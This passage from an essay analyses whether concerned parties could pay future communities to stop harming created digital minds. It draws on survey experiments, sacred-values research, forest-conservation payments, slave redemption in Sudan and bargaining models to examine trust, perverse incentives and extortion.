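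The group would also need far more money than anyone now spends on such minds. Most current funding is for research. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, invited applications for projects and fellowships on the potential consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $2 million, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*. Longview had run a similar round in 2025. AI companies could pay for this work themselves, but when Caviola and Saad wrote their 2025 report, they knew of only one leading developer, Anthropic, that had publicly taken up the issue. Anthropic had begun a research programme on the welfare of its models.

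For comparison, Manifund, a charitable funding platform, estimates that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects it to give $1 billion in 2026. Both figures are rough and based on public information. Matching the 2025 figure would take more than 200 of Longview's typical grants, even at the top of their range. Research grants address one cause of neglect, since they may show which systems can suffer, but they don't pay a host community to change how it treats those systems.

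Concern for all suffering can also lead buyers away from digital minds. In the comments on *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, Longview's announcement of its 2025 round, Vasco Grilo pointed to his own post, which asks whether improving the lives of soil animals will remain much more cost-effective than improving digital welfare for at least the next few decades. A buyer who thought it would, and who cared equally about all suffering, would have to spend her money on worms and mites first.

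Finally, the group would have to recognise that each class might suffer, though it wouldn't need to be certain. Suppose its members would pay 10 units to spare a mind that definitely suffered, but thought there was only a 1 percent chance that a simple game character did. They would pay at most 0.1 units per character, far below the price of 2. But if the one-off fix for harm A, at 2,000 units, covered a million copies of the character, it would cost only 0.002 units per copy, and the group would have good reason to buy it. A cheap fix can make it worthwhile to protect even minds that are very unlikely to suffer, as long as someone has considered whether they do. If the program also contained a smaller process that felt pain, and everyone took it for ordinary code, nobody would pay for a fix.

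## Would communities agree, and could anyone check?

People sometimes refuse deals that would leave them better off, and a host community that accepts a payment could secretly continue causing harm. Nobody can yet ask a host community what it would do. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft by the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, provides the closest evidence on willingness. It reports two survey experiments with 4,383 Americans in the run-up to the 2024 presidential election.

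In one experiment, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 to give to a political cause and that a stranger was about to give $100 to the opposing one. In the scenario, a friend suggested that they both give the money instead to a charity they both liked, such as a children's hospital. Among the half of respondents who considered Democratic and Republican causes, 86 percent accepted the deal, compared with 73 percent of the half who considered pro-choice and pro-life organisations.

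Pelc then tried to make the deal less appealing. In the last days of the campaign, he surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans and replaced the charity with public park conservation. Just over 83 percent still accepted, including 88 percent of moderate partisans and 78 percent of strong ones. It made almost no difference whether the survey described the opponent as moderate or strongly committed.

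In Pelc's first experiment, some respondents began by reading a short text about how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to agree. The effect was stronger among those who judged actions mainly by duty or principle, and it disappeared among those who judged them mainly by results. Concerned parties might therefore lose support by presenting a welfare floor as an ordinary political deal.

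The dollars were imaginary, so agreeing cost nothing. The deals were also symmetrical, since each side gave up a gift to its own cause, whereas a host community would change how it runs its minds in return for payment. The surveys suggest that most people don't object to moral trade in principle, but don't show what price a community would accept.

### Distrust and strong convictions

Pelc also asked people in the first experiment for their main reason to hesitate. The most common worry was that Taylor wouldn't keep the deal, which 27 percent chose for party donations and 23 percent for abortion. Fewer said they would be betraying their beliefs: 4 percent for party donations and 12 percent for abortion.

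His model shows why trust matters so much. Suppose a Democrat gains 1 point for each dollar to her party, loses 1 for each dollar to the Republicans, and gains half a point for each dollar to the charity. Without a deal, the two political gifts cancel out and she scores 0. If both sides keep the deal, the charity gets $200 and she scores 100. If she keeps it but Taylor secretly gives to the Republicans, she scores −50. She should agree only if she thinks the chance that Taylor will keep the deal is at least one in three.

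Now suppose she cares three times as much about party politics. An honest deal would still leave her 100 better off, but being cheated would leave her 250 worse off, so she needs to be about 71 percent sure that Taylor will keep the deal. In this model, people with stronger convictions need more trust to make a deal, which may be part of why committed partisans were less willing to agree. Pelc's own explanation is that they expect to give up more than a typical opponent would.

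A concerned party who pays a host community in cash risks only the cash. But if she agrees to stop campaigning against the community in return for a welfare floor, she takes the same risk as the committed Democrat. If the community cheats, she has given up her chance to stop the suffering by other means.

### When money makes refusal harder

Some people treat an issue as a *sacred value*, which means they refuse to trade it for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how such people respond to offers of money. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, and gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal.

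Some settlers read about a deal in which Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank. Others read about the same deal plus $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The rest read a version in which, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

All the respondents opposed the compromise, but 46 percent of the settlers said that giving up the land could never be permissible, no matter how much their people would benefit. The offer of money made these settlers angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, but had the opposite effect on the other settlers. The Palestinian students showed the same pattern.

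A sacrifice by the other side worked better. When Israel made a symbolic concession over something it held sacred, the odds that a student with sacred values would express intense anger or disgust fell by about half. The concession did not have to bring any material benefit. In one version, Israel recognised the Palestinians' right to their own state and apologised for the wrongs done to them. But these results measure outrage, and people who are less outraged by a deal may still reject it.

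The backfire effect doesn't occur with every sacred value. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports two online experiments with 1,997 Iranians. In the experiment on nuclear energy, 14 percent said that Iran should not give up its programme however great the benefits. Adding $40 billion or a threat of sanctions to a proposed deal made these people approve of it less and expect more public anger, though the drop in approval was only just statistically significant. In the experiment on nuclear weapons, 13 percent gave the same answer about the weapons programme, but neither money nor threats clearly changed their responses to the deal.

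Sacred values also don't rule out agreement between whole populations. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible peace deals and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical benefits such as freedom of movement and access to holy sites.

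A host community's reasons for harming created minds strongly affect what it would accept in exchange for stopping. Money should work where the suffering is only a by-product. But a community that re-enacts its ancestors' martyrdom with minds that really suffer may take an offer of cash as an insult. Those trying to protect the minds might do better to offer help preserving the ancestors' shrines, or to publicly acknowledge a wrong their own side once did to the community.

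Describing the same trade differently may help too. Scientific American reports that people are more willing to sell organs for transplant when told that it is the only way to prevent deaths. Ord suggests a virtual currency that people could exchange only for moral services, which might ease their discomfort about trading sacred things for ordinary ones.

### Would the community keep its promise?

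Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade and divides it into two problems. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other party is doing what it agreed to do. *Counterfactual trust* is confidence that it wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. A concerned party needs to know that the community is sparing its minds and would have harmed them without the payment.

Factual trust is easy at a greengrocer's, where the customer can see the apples before she pays. Moral trades are harder to check because they often continue for years and the buyer usually isn't there when the seller delivers. A host community would be an extreme case because it controls the hardware. It could show inspectors a painless version of a program and switch back when they left, or move the suffering minds to a computer the inspectors didn't know about.

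An audit would have to cover all of the community's computing and electricity use. If the declared minds needed only 60 percent of the power the community was using, inspectors could ask what the rest was for. They would also have to visit often, since fast-running minds could suffer for centuries of their own time between annual inspections. A community could still pass every inspection while its minds continued to suffer if the buyers had misjudged which processes cause suffering.

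Penalties make cheating less attractive when audits are imperfect. Ord suggests that each party put money in escrow and forfeit it if it breaks the deal. In the worked example, a community with 1,000 minds saves 2,000 units a year by secretly leaving harm A in place. If it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, a deposit of more than 20,000 would make the expected penalty larger than the savings. At 1 percent, the deposit would have to exceed 200,000, which a poor community might not have. Escrow also needs a neutral party that both sides trust to hold the money and judge whether anyone has cheated. Such a party may be hard to find in a world of self-governing communities.

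Repeated payment can work without a large deposit. Suppose the buyers pay 4 units per mind each year and stop for good if they catch the community cheating. An honest community spends 2 of those units removing the harm and keeps 2, while a cheating one keeps all 4 until it is caught. If the community could earn 5 percent a year on its money, it makes more by being honest whenever the annual chance of being caught is above 5 percent.

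The lower the price, the less the community loses if it is caught cheating, so the buyers need a better chance of catching it. They would need a 10 percent chance each year if they paid 3 units and a 50 percent chance if they paid 2.2. At exactly 2 units, the community would gain nothing from honesty and would cheat if it had any chance of getting away with it. The buyers may therefore have to pay somewhat more than the community's minimum to give it a reason to keep its promise, even though a lower price would let a limited budget cover more minds.

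Repeated payments also work best when nobody knows which one will be the last. If the contract ends on a fixed date, the community has no future payments to lose in the final year, so the buyers would need a deposit for that year.

The community has to trust the buyers as well. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a person should break a deal if doing so would have better results and she could avoid any penalty or damage to her reputation. A buyer who had already secured a year of good treatment for 1,000 minds might reason that the money she owes would now do more good elsewhere. A community would be safer if it dealt with people who think breaking a promise is always wrong, or if it asked buyers to put the year's payment in escrow before it changed anything.

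### Would it have spared the minds anyway?

None of these arrangements establishes counterfactual trust. An audit can show that a mind isn't suffering, but it can't show whether the mind would have suffered without the deal. A penalty gives the community a reason to keep its promise, but it doesn't show whether the community already planned to do what it promised. Ord says contract law seems unable to solve this problem. Even the people making a deal find it hard to know what they would have done without it. Paul may sincerely believe that he would have gone on eating meat without his deal with Victoria, but he can't know what he would have chosen five years later.

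The buyers can discount their offer for this doubt, as they would if they were unsure whether a mind suffers. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that the community would have removed harm A anyway, the deal is worth 5 units per mind to them instead of 10, so they should still accept a price of 4. They should refuse that price if the chance is above 60 percent. At 90 percent, they would be paying 40 units for each mind the deal actually spared.

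The cheapest offers are often the least likely to change anything. A community that already plans to fix the careless programming behind harm A loses nothing by promising to do it, so it can underbid a community that would otherwise leave the harm in place. If buyers choose the lowest price, they may spend their whole budget on minds that would not have suffered anyway.

When sparing the minds is expensive for the community, those paying for it can be more confident that their payment makes a difference. Ord notes that counterfactual trust is high in most ordinary trade because a greengrocer, for example, is very unlikely to give vegetables away. Likewise, a community that gives its minds no moral weight is unlikely to accept a large loss on their behalf without being paid. Those paying have more reason for doubt when the community has some sympathy for its minds, or when painless methods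 may soon work just as well as painful ones.

A long relationship helps with factual trust, since the community has more future payments to lose. But Ord points out that it makes counterfactual trust harder, because nobody can predict what a party would have been doing many years later. Suppose the buyers sign a 50-year contract to secure a low price, and after ten years a new painless method outperforms the old one. For the next 40 years, they would be paying the community to use a method it would have chosen anyway. They could avoid this by agreeing to review the contract whenever the technology changed, but the community would then have an incentive to hide how well the new method worked.

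### What happened when people paid for forests

Governments and charities have faced similar problems in paying people not to cut down forests. Pelc counts some of these payments as moral trades. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Norway and other rich countries support the Amazon Fund, which pays to reduce deforestation in Brazil. But even if a forest is still standing, the money may not be what saved it.

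Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, tested conservation payments in a randomised trial in 121 Ugandan villages. In 60 of them, forest owners could receive 70,000 Ugandan shillings a year, about $28 at the time, for each hectare they conserved. After two years, satellite images showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2 percent in these villages and by 9.1 percent in the others, so the payments had prevented about half of the loss. The researchers found no evidence that owners who joined had cut down trees on nearby land instead.

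Still, more than 90 percent of the tree cover would have survived those two years without any payment. Suppose an owner enrolled 100 hectares and his forest shrank at the village average rates. The programme would pay him 14 million shillings over two years and save about 5 hectares. Each hectare saved would cost nearly 3 million shillings, about 20 times the 140,000 shillings paid per enrolled hectare. The programme's real cost per hectare saved was lower, because many owners in those villages never joined. The programme was still good value, since the researchers valued the delay in carbon emissions at 2.4 times its cost.

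Critics of Costa Rica's national programme, which began paying landowners in 1997, have argued that much of the money went to people who had no plans to clear their land. A landowner whose forest is too steep or remote to farm gives up very little by enrolling it, just as a host community gives up nothing by promising a repair it has already scheduled. Payments can change what people do, but their effect depends on who signs up.

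Concerned parties could copy the Ugandan design. If there were 200 similar host communities, the parties could make offers to 100 chosen at random and compare how the two groups treated their minds. They would learn how much difference the payments made on average, but not which communities would have changed anyway. The trial would also leave the minds in the other 100 communities unprotected while it ran. If the budget could cover only 100 communities, though, choosing them at random would not leave any more minds unprotected.

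Protecting created minds differs from protecting forests in two ways. A satellite can photograph trees without the owner's permission, but buyers could study the minds in the other 100 communities only if those communities let them in. Buyers might have to pay for access, which could change how the communities behaved. The second difference favours created minds. If an owner takes the money for two years and then fells the whole forest, the payments have only delayed the loss. But if the payments spare a mind two years of pain, it keeps that benefit whatever happens to it later.

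### Contracts that nobody can break

Advanced technology might solve the problem of factual trust. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, letting people trade without trusting each other. Under such a contract, an AI system that both sides had inspected might control the host community's computers and block any program that broke the agreed welfare floor. The community would then be unable to cheat, so the buyers would no longer need to detect cheating. But the system would have to control every computer the community owned, including any built later, and the community would have to accept that it could never remove the system.

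Tomasik is less confident about agreements over very long distances. He imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. The most distant members would need 55 million years to send their representatives as digital signals and another 55 million to receive the decisions. If the galaxies had a trillion years before cosmic expansion pulled them too far apart, they could still complete about 10,000 rounds of negotiation. Checking that everyone kept to the results would be harder. The congress could send inspectors to each galaxy, but Tomasik asks who would stop a galaxy from destroying them and then reporting at the next session that the inspections had gone smoothly.

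Repeated payments would stop working over much shorter distances. If news of a breach took 50 years to reach the buyers and their response took another 50 to return, the community would lose nothing for a century. At an interest rate of 5 percent, losing 1,000 units in 100 years matters about as much as losing 8 units today. Unless the community was unusually patient, the threat to stop paying would hardly influence it.

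Tomasik therefore prefers arrangements that don't depend on distant inspectors. If every galaxy contained a balanced mix of factions, the people who cared about suffering could watch their neighbours directly and would have enough power to enforce the agreement. But one faction might eliminate the others, and distant galaxies might never find out or be able to help. The factions could also divide up the universe before anyone left, or agree on a single set of instructions for every spacecraft to carry, so that nobody could cheat by claiming more than their share.

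If the factions agreed on the instructions in advance, such as a ban on painful simulations that every spacecraft must carry, they could inspect the spacecraft while they were still close together. But Tomasik doubts that complex, learning minds could keep their original goals for billions of years. If their values drifted after they lost contact, the ban might stop working, with no one nearby to enforce it.

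Even a perfect contract can guarantee only what a community does after signing. Buyers also need to know what the community would have done without an offer, which is the problem of counterfactual trust. Superintelligent advisers might help by predicting this from the community's records and plans, and from how similar communities behave. But a very detailed prediction could cause the kind of suffering the trade is meant to prevent. To find out whether the community would have tortured its minds, the advisers might have to simulate the community, including those minds, and the simulated minds might suffer too.

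A simpler approach is to set the default by date, so that buyers pay only to end harms a community was already causing before it could have expected an offer. This would exclude a community that started harming minds in order to be paid. But the buyers would need trustworthy records from that time, and they might still pay a community that had been about to stop.

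## Would payment encourage harm or extortion?

Offering money to spare created minds could put more of them in danger. A host community might create suffering minds, or choose painful methods, so that someone will pay it to stop. Buyers might also wait until a community has harmed its minds before offering to pay, and so act too late. Or a community with no use for the suffering might threaten to cause it unless buyers paid.

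### Harm in the hope of payment

Ord gives the example of someone who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless because somebody else will cover the loss. He accepts that, without good ways to deal with such incentives, moral trade could lose a significant part of its value in some areas.

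A host community could behave in the same way when it chooses its software. Suppose it can run a painful program or a painless one, and the painless one is cheaper by 1 unit per mind per year. Without buyers, it would choose the painless one. Now suppose that buyers pay 4 units per mind per year to any community that gives up a painful program. If the community installs the painful program and finds a buyer, it switches and gains 4. If it finds none, it loses 1 for each year it keeps the painful program. Installing the painful program is profitable on average whenever the chance of finding a buyer is above one in five. At an even chance, the community gains an average of 1.5 units per mind per year, and half of the minds it put on the painful program go on suffering.

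Ord doubts that such incentives could make moral trade do more harm than good. He says people would stop making offers in an area if they strongly believed those offers were making things worse overall.

That is a good reply when buyers can see what their offers do, but they may never hear of a community that took up a painful program and failed to find a buyer. Suppose their offers persuade 10 communities to end painful programs, but another 40 start them in the hope of payment, and 15 of those find a buyer and stop. The buyers see 25 communities give up painful programs and think the policy is working, while the number of communities using such programs has risen by 15.

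Even buyers who knew all this might go on paying. Suppose ten buyers each add 5 percentage points to a community's chance of finding a buyer, for a total of 50 percent. If one of them withdraws, the chance falls to 45 percent and the gamble is still profitable. She has given up the chance to relieve some minds without changing what any community does. At least seven of the ten would have to stop together to bring the chance below 20 percent. Large groups of buyers struggle to fund good deals because each buyer can leave it to the others, and they might find it just as hard to stop making bad deals.

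Paying less would weaken the incentive. At a price of 2.2 instead of 4, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a buyer exceeds 31 percent. But a community that earns little from a deal also has little to lose by cheating on it, so buyers can't solve both problems by adjusting the price alone.

Paying only for harms that a community was causing before some fixed date would not be enough either. People will keep founding communities and inventing new kinds of mind, and buyers who excluded all of them would eventually protect very few minds.

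A contract that pays for each mind rewards a community for making more of them. Suppose the community creates an extra mind that has no other purpose. Each year it collects 4 units for sparing that mind harm A, spends 2 on removing the harm and 1 on running the mind, and keeps 1. With a budget of 5,000 units, the buyers can pay for 1,250 minds, so a community that needs only 1,000 has a reason to create 250 more. The extra minds are spared harm A, but they use up a fifth of a budget that could have protected minds elsewhere. A flat fee for the whole community would remove this incentive, because an extra mind would bring in no more money.

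### Buying slaves to free them

In the 1990s, campaigners faced a similar problem in Sudan. Raiders were taking women and children from Dinka villages in southern Sudan, and they often killed the men, stole the livestock and burned the houses. Christian Solidarity International and other groups bought some of the captives to free them, and critics feared that the money would encourage more raids.

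The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed the question in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption*. Rogers and Swinnerton (2004), in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, set out the supply-and-demand diagram behind their argument. Redeemers, who buy slaves to free them, compete for captives with owners who want their labour. This pushes up the price, so owners buy fewer people and fewer end up in lasting slavery. But the higher price also makes raiding more profitable, so raiders capture more people.

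The size of each effect depends on how strongly raiders respond to the price. Suppose owners buy 1,000 people a year at $20 each, and 20 fewer for every dollar the price rises. Redeemers then start buying 400 people a year.

| Raiders' response to a higher price | New price | People captured | People bought by owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't capture any more people | $40 | 1,000 | 600 |
| They capture 20 more for each extra dollar | $30 | 1,200 | 800 |
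| They can supply any number at $20 | $20 | 1,400 | 1,000 |

In the first case, everyone the redeemers free would otherwise have gone to an owner. In the second, only half would have, and raiders would never have captured the other 200 without the redeemers' money. In the third, the redeemers free 400 people a year and owners still buy as many as before. Owners don't end up with more slaves in any of these cases.

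Rogers and Swinnerton add that buyers and sellers need time to find each other, so the price alone can't show whether redeemers make raiding more profitable. In their model, a slave's labour is worth the same to every owner, say $100, and no owner will sell for less. A raider will accept less, because he has already paid the cost of the capture and has no use for the captive. If he and a buyer have equal bargaining power, they settle on $50. If he expects to wait a year for a sale and the interest rate is 1 percent a month, that $50 is worth about $44 to him on the day of the raid. If the arrival of redeemers cuts the wait to six months, it is worth about $47. A raid that costs him $46 per captive is now profitable, even though the price is still $50.

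The redeemers still free more people than the extra raids capture, partly because each further capture costs the raiders more than the last. But redeemers who pay $50 never free anyone already working for an owner, because owners won't sell for less than $100. Rogers and Swinnerton point out that an offer slightly above $100 might reduce raiding, since owners would also start selling and raiders would have to compete with them for buyers.

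The evidence from Sudan does not show which of these things happened. Jok Madut Jok, who observed slavery there, reported that the price stayed at around $50 after the international groups arrived. Defenders of redemption took this as a sign that redemption did no harm, but it is weak evidence for that. In the table, the price stays the same only when raiders replace everyone the redeemers buy, and in the model with waiting times, raids can increase at a constant price.

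Christian Solidarity International also stated in 2002 that raids had decreased since 1998 while it was freeing more and more slaves, and that a United Nations investigator had confirmed the trend. Rogers and Swinnerton reply that other efforts to stop the raids were under way at the same time. They agree with Jok that there was no empirical evidence on how redemption affected raiding. Because the raids were so violent, they advise redeemers in such situations to be extremely cautious.

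Their caution depends on how much people suffer at the start. They contrast the raids in Sudan with trafficking by deception, where a victim often sets out willingly and the worst treatment begins after the trafficker hands her over. Encouraging a few more such journeys, which redeemers could then interrupt, might be a more acceptable risk than encouraging more raids.

Whether payment encouraged harm to created minds would depend largely on what buyers accepted as proof of danger. If buyers demanded proof that a mind really would suffer, a community might run it in pain for a week to show them, and a fast-running mind could experience that week as many years. Buyers would do better to accept weaker proof, such as old records of which programs the community had used.

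In Sudan, the damage is limited because each new captive is harder to take than the last, but the thousandth copy of a digital mind costs no more to make than the tenth. If a fund bought suffering minds one by one and ran them in comfort elsewhere, the community could replace each mind it sold, which would put the fund in the position of the redeemers in the table's last row. A welfare floor avoids this if it covers every mind of a class, including future copies. For Sudan, Rogers and Swinnerton proposed considering a scheme to pay the Baggara, who carried out the raids, not to raid at all, which is closer to a welfare floor than to redemption.

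### Buyers who wait too long

Buyers may also respond too slowly to a real danger. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, asks why rich countries don't buy the tropical forests that they value more than the owners value the timber. A conservation buyer, unlike someone buying a car to use, already has what they want while the owner leaves the forest standing, so they are in no hurry to pay.

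Harstad illustrates this with a Roman legend. A woman offered nine books of prophecy to King Tarquinius Superbus, who refused her price. She burned three and asked the same amount for the other six. He laughed at her, so she burned three more, and he paid the original price for the last three. In a recent case, villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. They received little of the money and retaliated by killing as many as 900 dolphins.

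In Harstad's model, a buyer decides each year whether to pay for the forest. If the buyer doesn't pay, the owner decides whether to cut it down. If there were only one year, an unpaid owner would certainly cut, so the buyer would pay.

Harstad finds that when there is no final year and strategies stay the same from year to year, both sides must act partly at random unless the price is very low. If the owner were sure of a good payment next year, it would leave the forest standing, and the buyer would then have no need to pay. If the owner were sure to cut this year, the buyer would hurry to pay, and the owner would then do better to wait for the money. The buyer therefore pays, and the owner cuts, just often enough to leave the other side indifferent between acting and waiting.

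Let *C* be what the owner gains by cutting, *E* what the buyer loses if that happens, *P* the price, and *δ* the value today of one unit received next year. If owning the forest brings the buyer no further benefit or cost, the chance of payment in any year is

*C*(1 − *δ*) / [*δ*(*P* − *C*)]

and, if no payment comes, the chance that the owner cuts is

(1 − *δ*)*P* / (*E* − *δP*)

The same formulas could describe a community that has 1,000 scanned minds in storage and could gain 2 units from each by permanently putting it to painful work. Suppose the concerned parties would give up 10 units per mind to prevent this, the price is 4, and a unit next year is worth 0.95 today. The chance that they pay in any year is about 5.3 percent. If they don't, the community has a 3.2 percent chance of starting the painful work that year. The minds have a 63 percent chance of being protected and a 37 percent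 chance of ending up in pain, although both sides would have gained from a deal in the first year. If the parties can deal with a few minds at a time, these percentages are shares of the minds instead, and about 370 of the 1,000 end up in pain.

Higher prices make this worse. When the price is high, even a small yearly chance of payment is enough to keep the owner waiting, so the buyers pay less often. At a price of 8, the minds have only about a 10 percent chance of protection. Buyers who care more can also make it worse, because they have more to lose and agree to a higher price. If both sides are extremely patient and split the gains equally, raising the buyers' loss from 10 units to 40 reduces the chance of an eventual purchase from 25 percent to about 9 percent.

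The owner also profits from making destruction more attractive. Harstad notes that a forest owner has a strong incentive to invest in roads and logging capacity, since the buyer then has to pay more often to prevent cutting. A community could likewise build the equipment for painful work partly to get buyers to act sooner. But Harstad takes the forest as given, so his model doesn't cover a community that creates minds as hostages in order to sell them.

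The model applies to minds that are at risk but not yet suffering, whereas Harm A is already happening. Buyers who value a year's relief at 10 units and can have it for 4 lose 6 units per mind by waiting a year, so they have reason to pay now unless they expect a lower price or hope that somebody else will pay. Their willingness to pay now gives a community a reason to start a harm it has only planned. Communities will begin sooner if buyers pay only to end harm that is under way, and will announce more plans if buyers also pay to prevent planned harm.

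Harstad's result also assumes that the buyer can choose not to negotiate. If the buyer had to negotiate, the two sides would reach a deal immediately. Concerned parties could bind themselves by setting up a fund that had to open talks within a month of learning about an endangered class of minds. But the fund would then have to listen to anyone who made a threat.

Buyers could also lease conservation by paying the owner for a limited period. In *The market for conservation and other hostages*, the published version of the paper, Harstad (2016) finds that leasing is better than buying only when the owner has much to gain from destruction and protection would be expensive for the buyer. This could explain why people buy land for conservation at home but lease it abroad, where it would be harder for them to guard.

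Created minds would often fit the conditions for leasing. A buyer who acquired 1,000 minds would have to run them, and could never be sure that the community hadn't kept copies. The buyer could avoid both problems by leaving the minds where they are and paying the community each year to spare them. But Harstad finds that leasing is inefficient for much the same reasons as buying. If the community seems likely to spare its minds for another year, buyers are again tempted not to pay.

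### When a trade becomes a threat

Whether an offer is a trade or a threat depends on what the community would do if there were no concerned parties. Harm A saves the community 2 units per mind, so it would cause the harm anyway. When it offers to remove the harm, a concerned party can refuse and be no worse off than if the two had never met. Now suppose the community also has a painful setting that costs it 1 unit per mind and brings it no benefit. Without concerned parties, it would never use this setting. But if people would give up 10 units per mind to prevent the suffering, the community might threaten to use it unless they pay 8.

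Forethought describes the same situation with two people, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

Trade is harder to distinguish from extortion when a community had already planned some harm. Suppose it was going to run 1,000 minds with harm A for its own purposes, then hears about the buyers and announces that it will run 3,000. Paying to spare the original 1,000 is a trade, but paying to spare the additional 2,000 is giving in to extortion. The community will say that it had always planned to run all 3,000, and the buyers will find that hard to disprove.

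A trade can become extortion even while everyone keeps doing the same thing. During a long contract, a better painless program might appear that the community would switch to even without payment. If the community keeps the old program ready and says it will switch back unless it receives its usual 4 units per mind, it is charging the buyers for not doing something it no longer has any other reason to do.

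Hard bargaining can also sound like a threat. A community that would cause harm A even if there were no buyers might announce that the minds will suffer unless it gets 9 units for each of them. The buyers may resent this, but refusing would only leave them with the outcome they would have faced anyway.

A threat is harder to make believable. If the buyers refuse, a community with the useless painful setting has to spend 1 unit per mind to carry out its threat, and it gets nothing in return. Buyers who know this can ignore the threat, so an extortionist needs a way to commit itself in advance. The iron-clad contracts that might make moral trade trustworthy could also make threats believable, since a community could use one to guarantee that it will hurt minds as easily as that it will spare them.

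### How much harm could threats do?

Forethought worries most about threats that people carry out. It argues that even a small risk of them could destroy much of the value of a future in which groups with different values bargain with each other. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources. If 99 of them each do 1 unit of good, and people use the last one to carry out threats that do 100 units of harm, the harm outweighs all the good and the total is 99 − 100, or −1.

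More generally, if a unit of resources used for threats does *k* times as much harm as a unit used elsewhere does good, the total falls below zero once threats take up more than 1/(1 + *k*) of all resources. This threshold is 50 percent if *k* is 1, about 9 percent if *k* is 10, and about 0.1 percent if *k* is 1,000.

Nobody knows the right value of *k*, but Forethought gives several reasons why it could be large. On some moral views, bad things count for more than good ones. On others, there is a limit to how good the world can be but no comparable limit to how bad it can be, so extra good things can't make up for the bad. Even if happiness and suffering count equally, intense suffering might take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to balance it. If *k* were only 1, executed threats that took up 1 percent of resources would reduce the total from 100 to 98.

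Extortion can do great damage even if the victims always pay. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. In the worked example, a community that demanded 8 units per mind to spare 625 minds would take the buyers' entire budget of 5,000. No mind would suffer from the threat itself, but all 1,000 minds with harm A would lose their protection.

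People with a suffering-focused view are the most vulnerable to extortion. An extortionist looks for an act that takes few resources and that the victim will give up a lot to prevent. Suppose 1 unit of resources can produce misery that most altruists would give up 2 units to prevent, while someone with a suffering-focused view would give up 100. The extortionist can demand 50 times as much from the person with the suffering-focused view.

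Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering also has fewer ways to retaliate. She could threaten to destroy a monument that the community loves, but she would be unlikely to threaten to create suffering. If someone carries out a threat against her, good outcomes elsewhere will console her little. She might think a universe with 99 wonderful galaxies and one terrible one is worse than an empty universe, while a person who greatly values happy lives might be glad it exists.

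Seeking trades could increase the danger. If someone publicly offers to pay 10 units to end a certain kind of pain, an extortionist learns what to threaten and how much to ask for. Forethought says that learning about threats can also make them more likely, so people hesitate to share their work, which is partly why very little public writing on the subject exists. It adds that it has not looked into the issue in depth. Its claims about how often people would make or carry out threats therefore have little evidence behind them, although the arithmetic shows why even a low rate would matter.

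### Could anything stop extortion?

The simplest defence is to refuse to pay. In the example of the useless painful setting, the community gains 8 units per mind if the buyers give in and loses 1 if they refuse and it carries out the threat. The threat is worth making if the chance of the buyers giving in is above one in nine. If everyone knows that the chance is lower, the community has no reason to make the threat, and the buyers lose nothing by being ready to refuse.

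It is hard for buyers to convince others that they will refuse to pay ransoms. A community that doubts their resolve, or that committed itself before it learned about their policy, may go ahead with the harm. To keep to their policy, the buyers must then let minds suffer when they could have saved each one for 8 units. The more they care about suffering, the harder this is, and the community knows that. The buyers might be more convincing if they gave their money to a fund whose rules forbade paying ransoms. But if the community could also bind itself, each side would have a reason to commit first and leave the other to give way.

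A strict refusal policy would also block some good trades, because a community that really had planned a harm can't always prove it. Suppose 80 of every 100 offers are genuine and buyers can't tell which. Refusing all 100 would discourage the 20 extortionists but leave the minds in the other 80 communities to suffer.

Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) describes another defence, which is to redirect threats towards something harmless. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a person or an AI system adopts to draw threats away from what they really care about. For example, a concerned party might negotiate through an AI system designed to treat the display of a certain meaningless pattern on the community's screens as if it were as bad as the torture of 1,000 minds. The community could then threaten to display the pattern instead of torturing minds. If the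 negotiator refused and the community carried out its threat, nobody would suffer.

This works only if the extortionist prefers the harmless target. The negotiator must be at least as likely to pay to prevent the pattern as to prevent torture, and the community has to believe this. The community might well accept the substitute, since displaying a pattern takes fewer resources than running 1,000 minds in pain. But the concerned party would still lose whatever her negotiator paid, and threats this easy to make might become more common. People can't easily adopt a new goal, so the method suits AI negotiators better than humans. It also doesn't protect minds whose suffering is useful to the community, because harm A saves the community 2 units per mind whatever the buyers' negotiator cares about.

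Rules against threats would protect everyone, including people who can't refuse convincingly. In the illustration with 100 units, preventing all threats would be worthwhile even if it used half the world's resources, since the other half would still do 50 units of good, compared with a total of −1. Forethought likewise concludes that we should try hard to prevent executed threats, even if that means giving up a lot. But it doubts that groups with different values would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would be stable.

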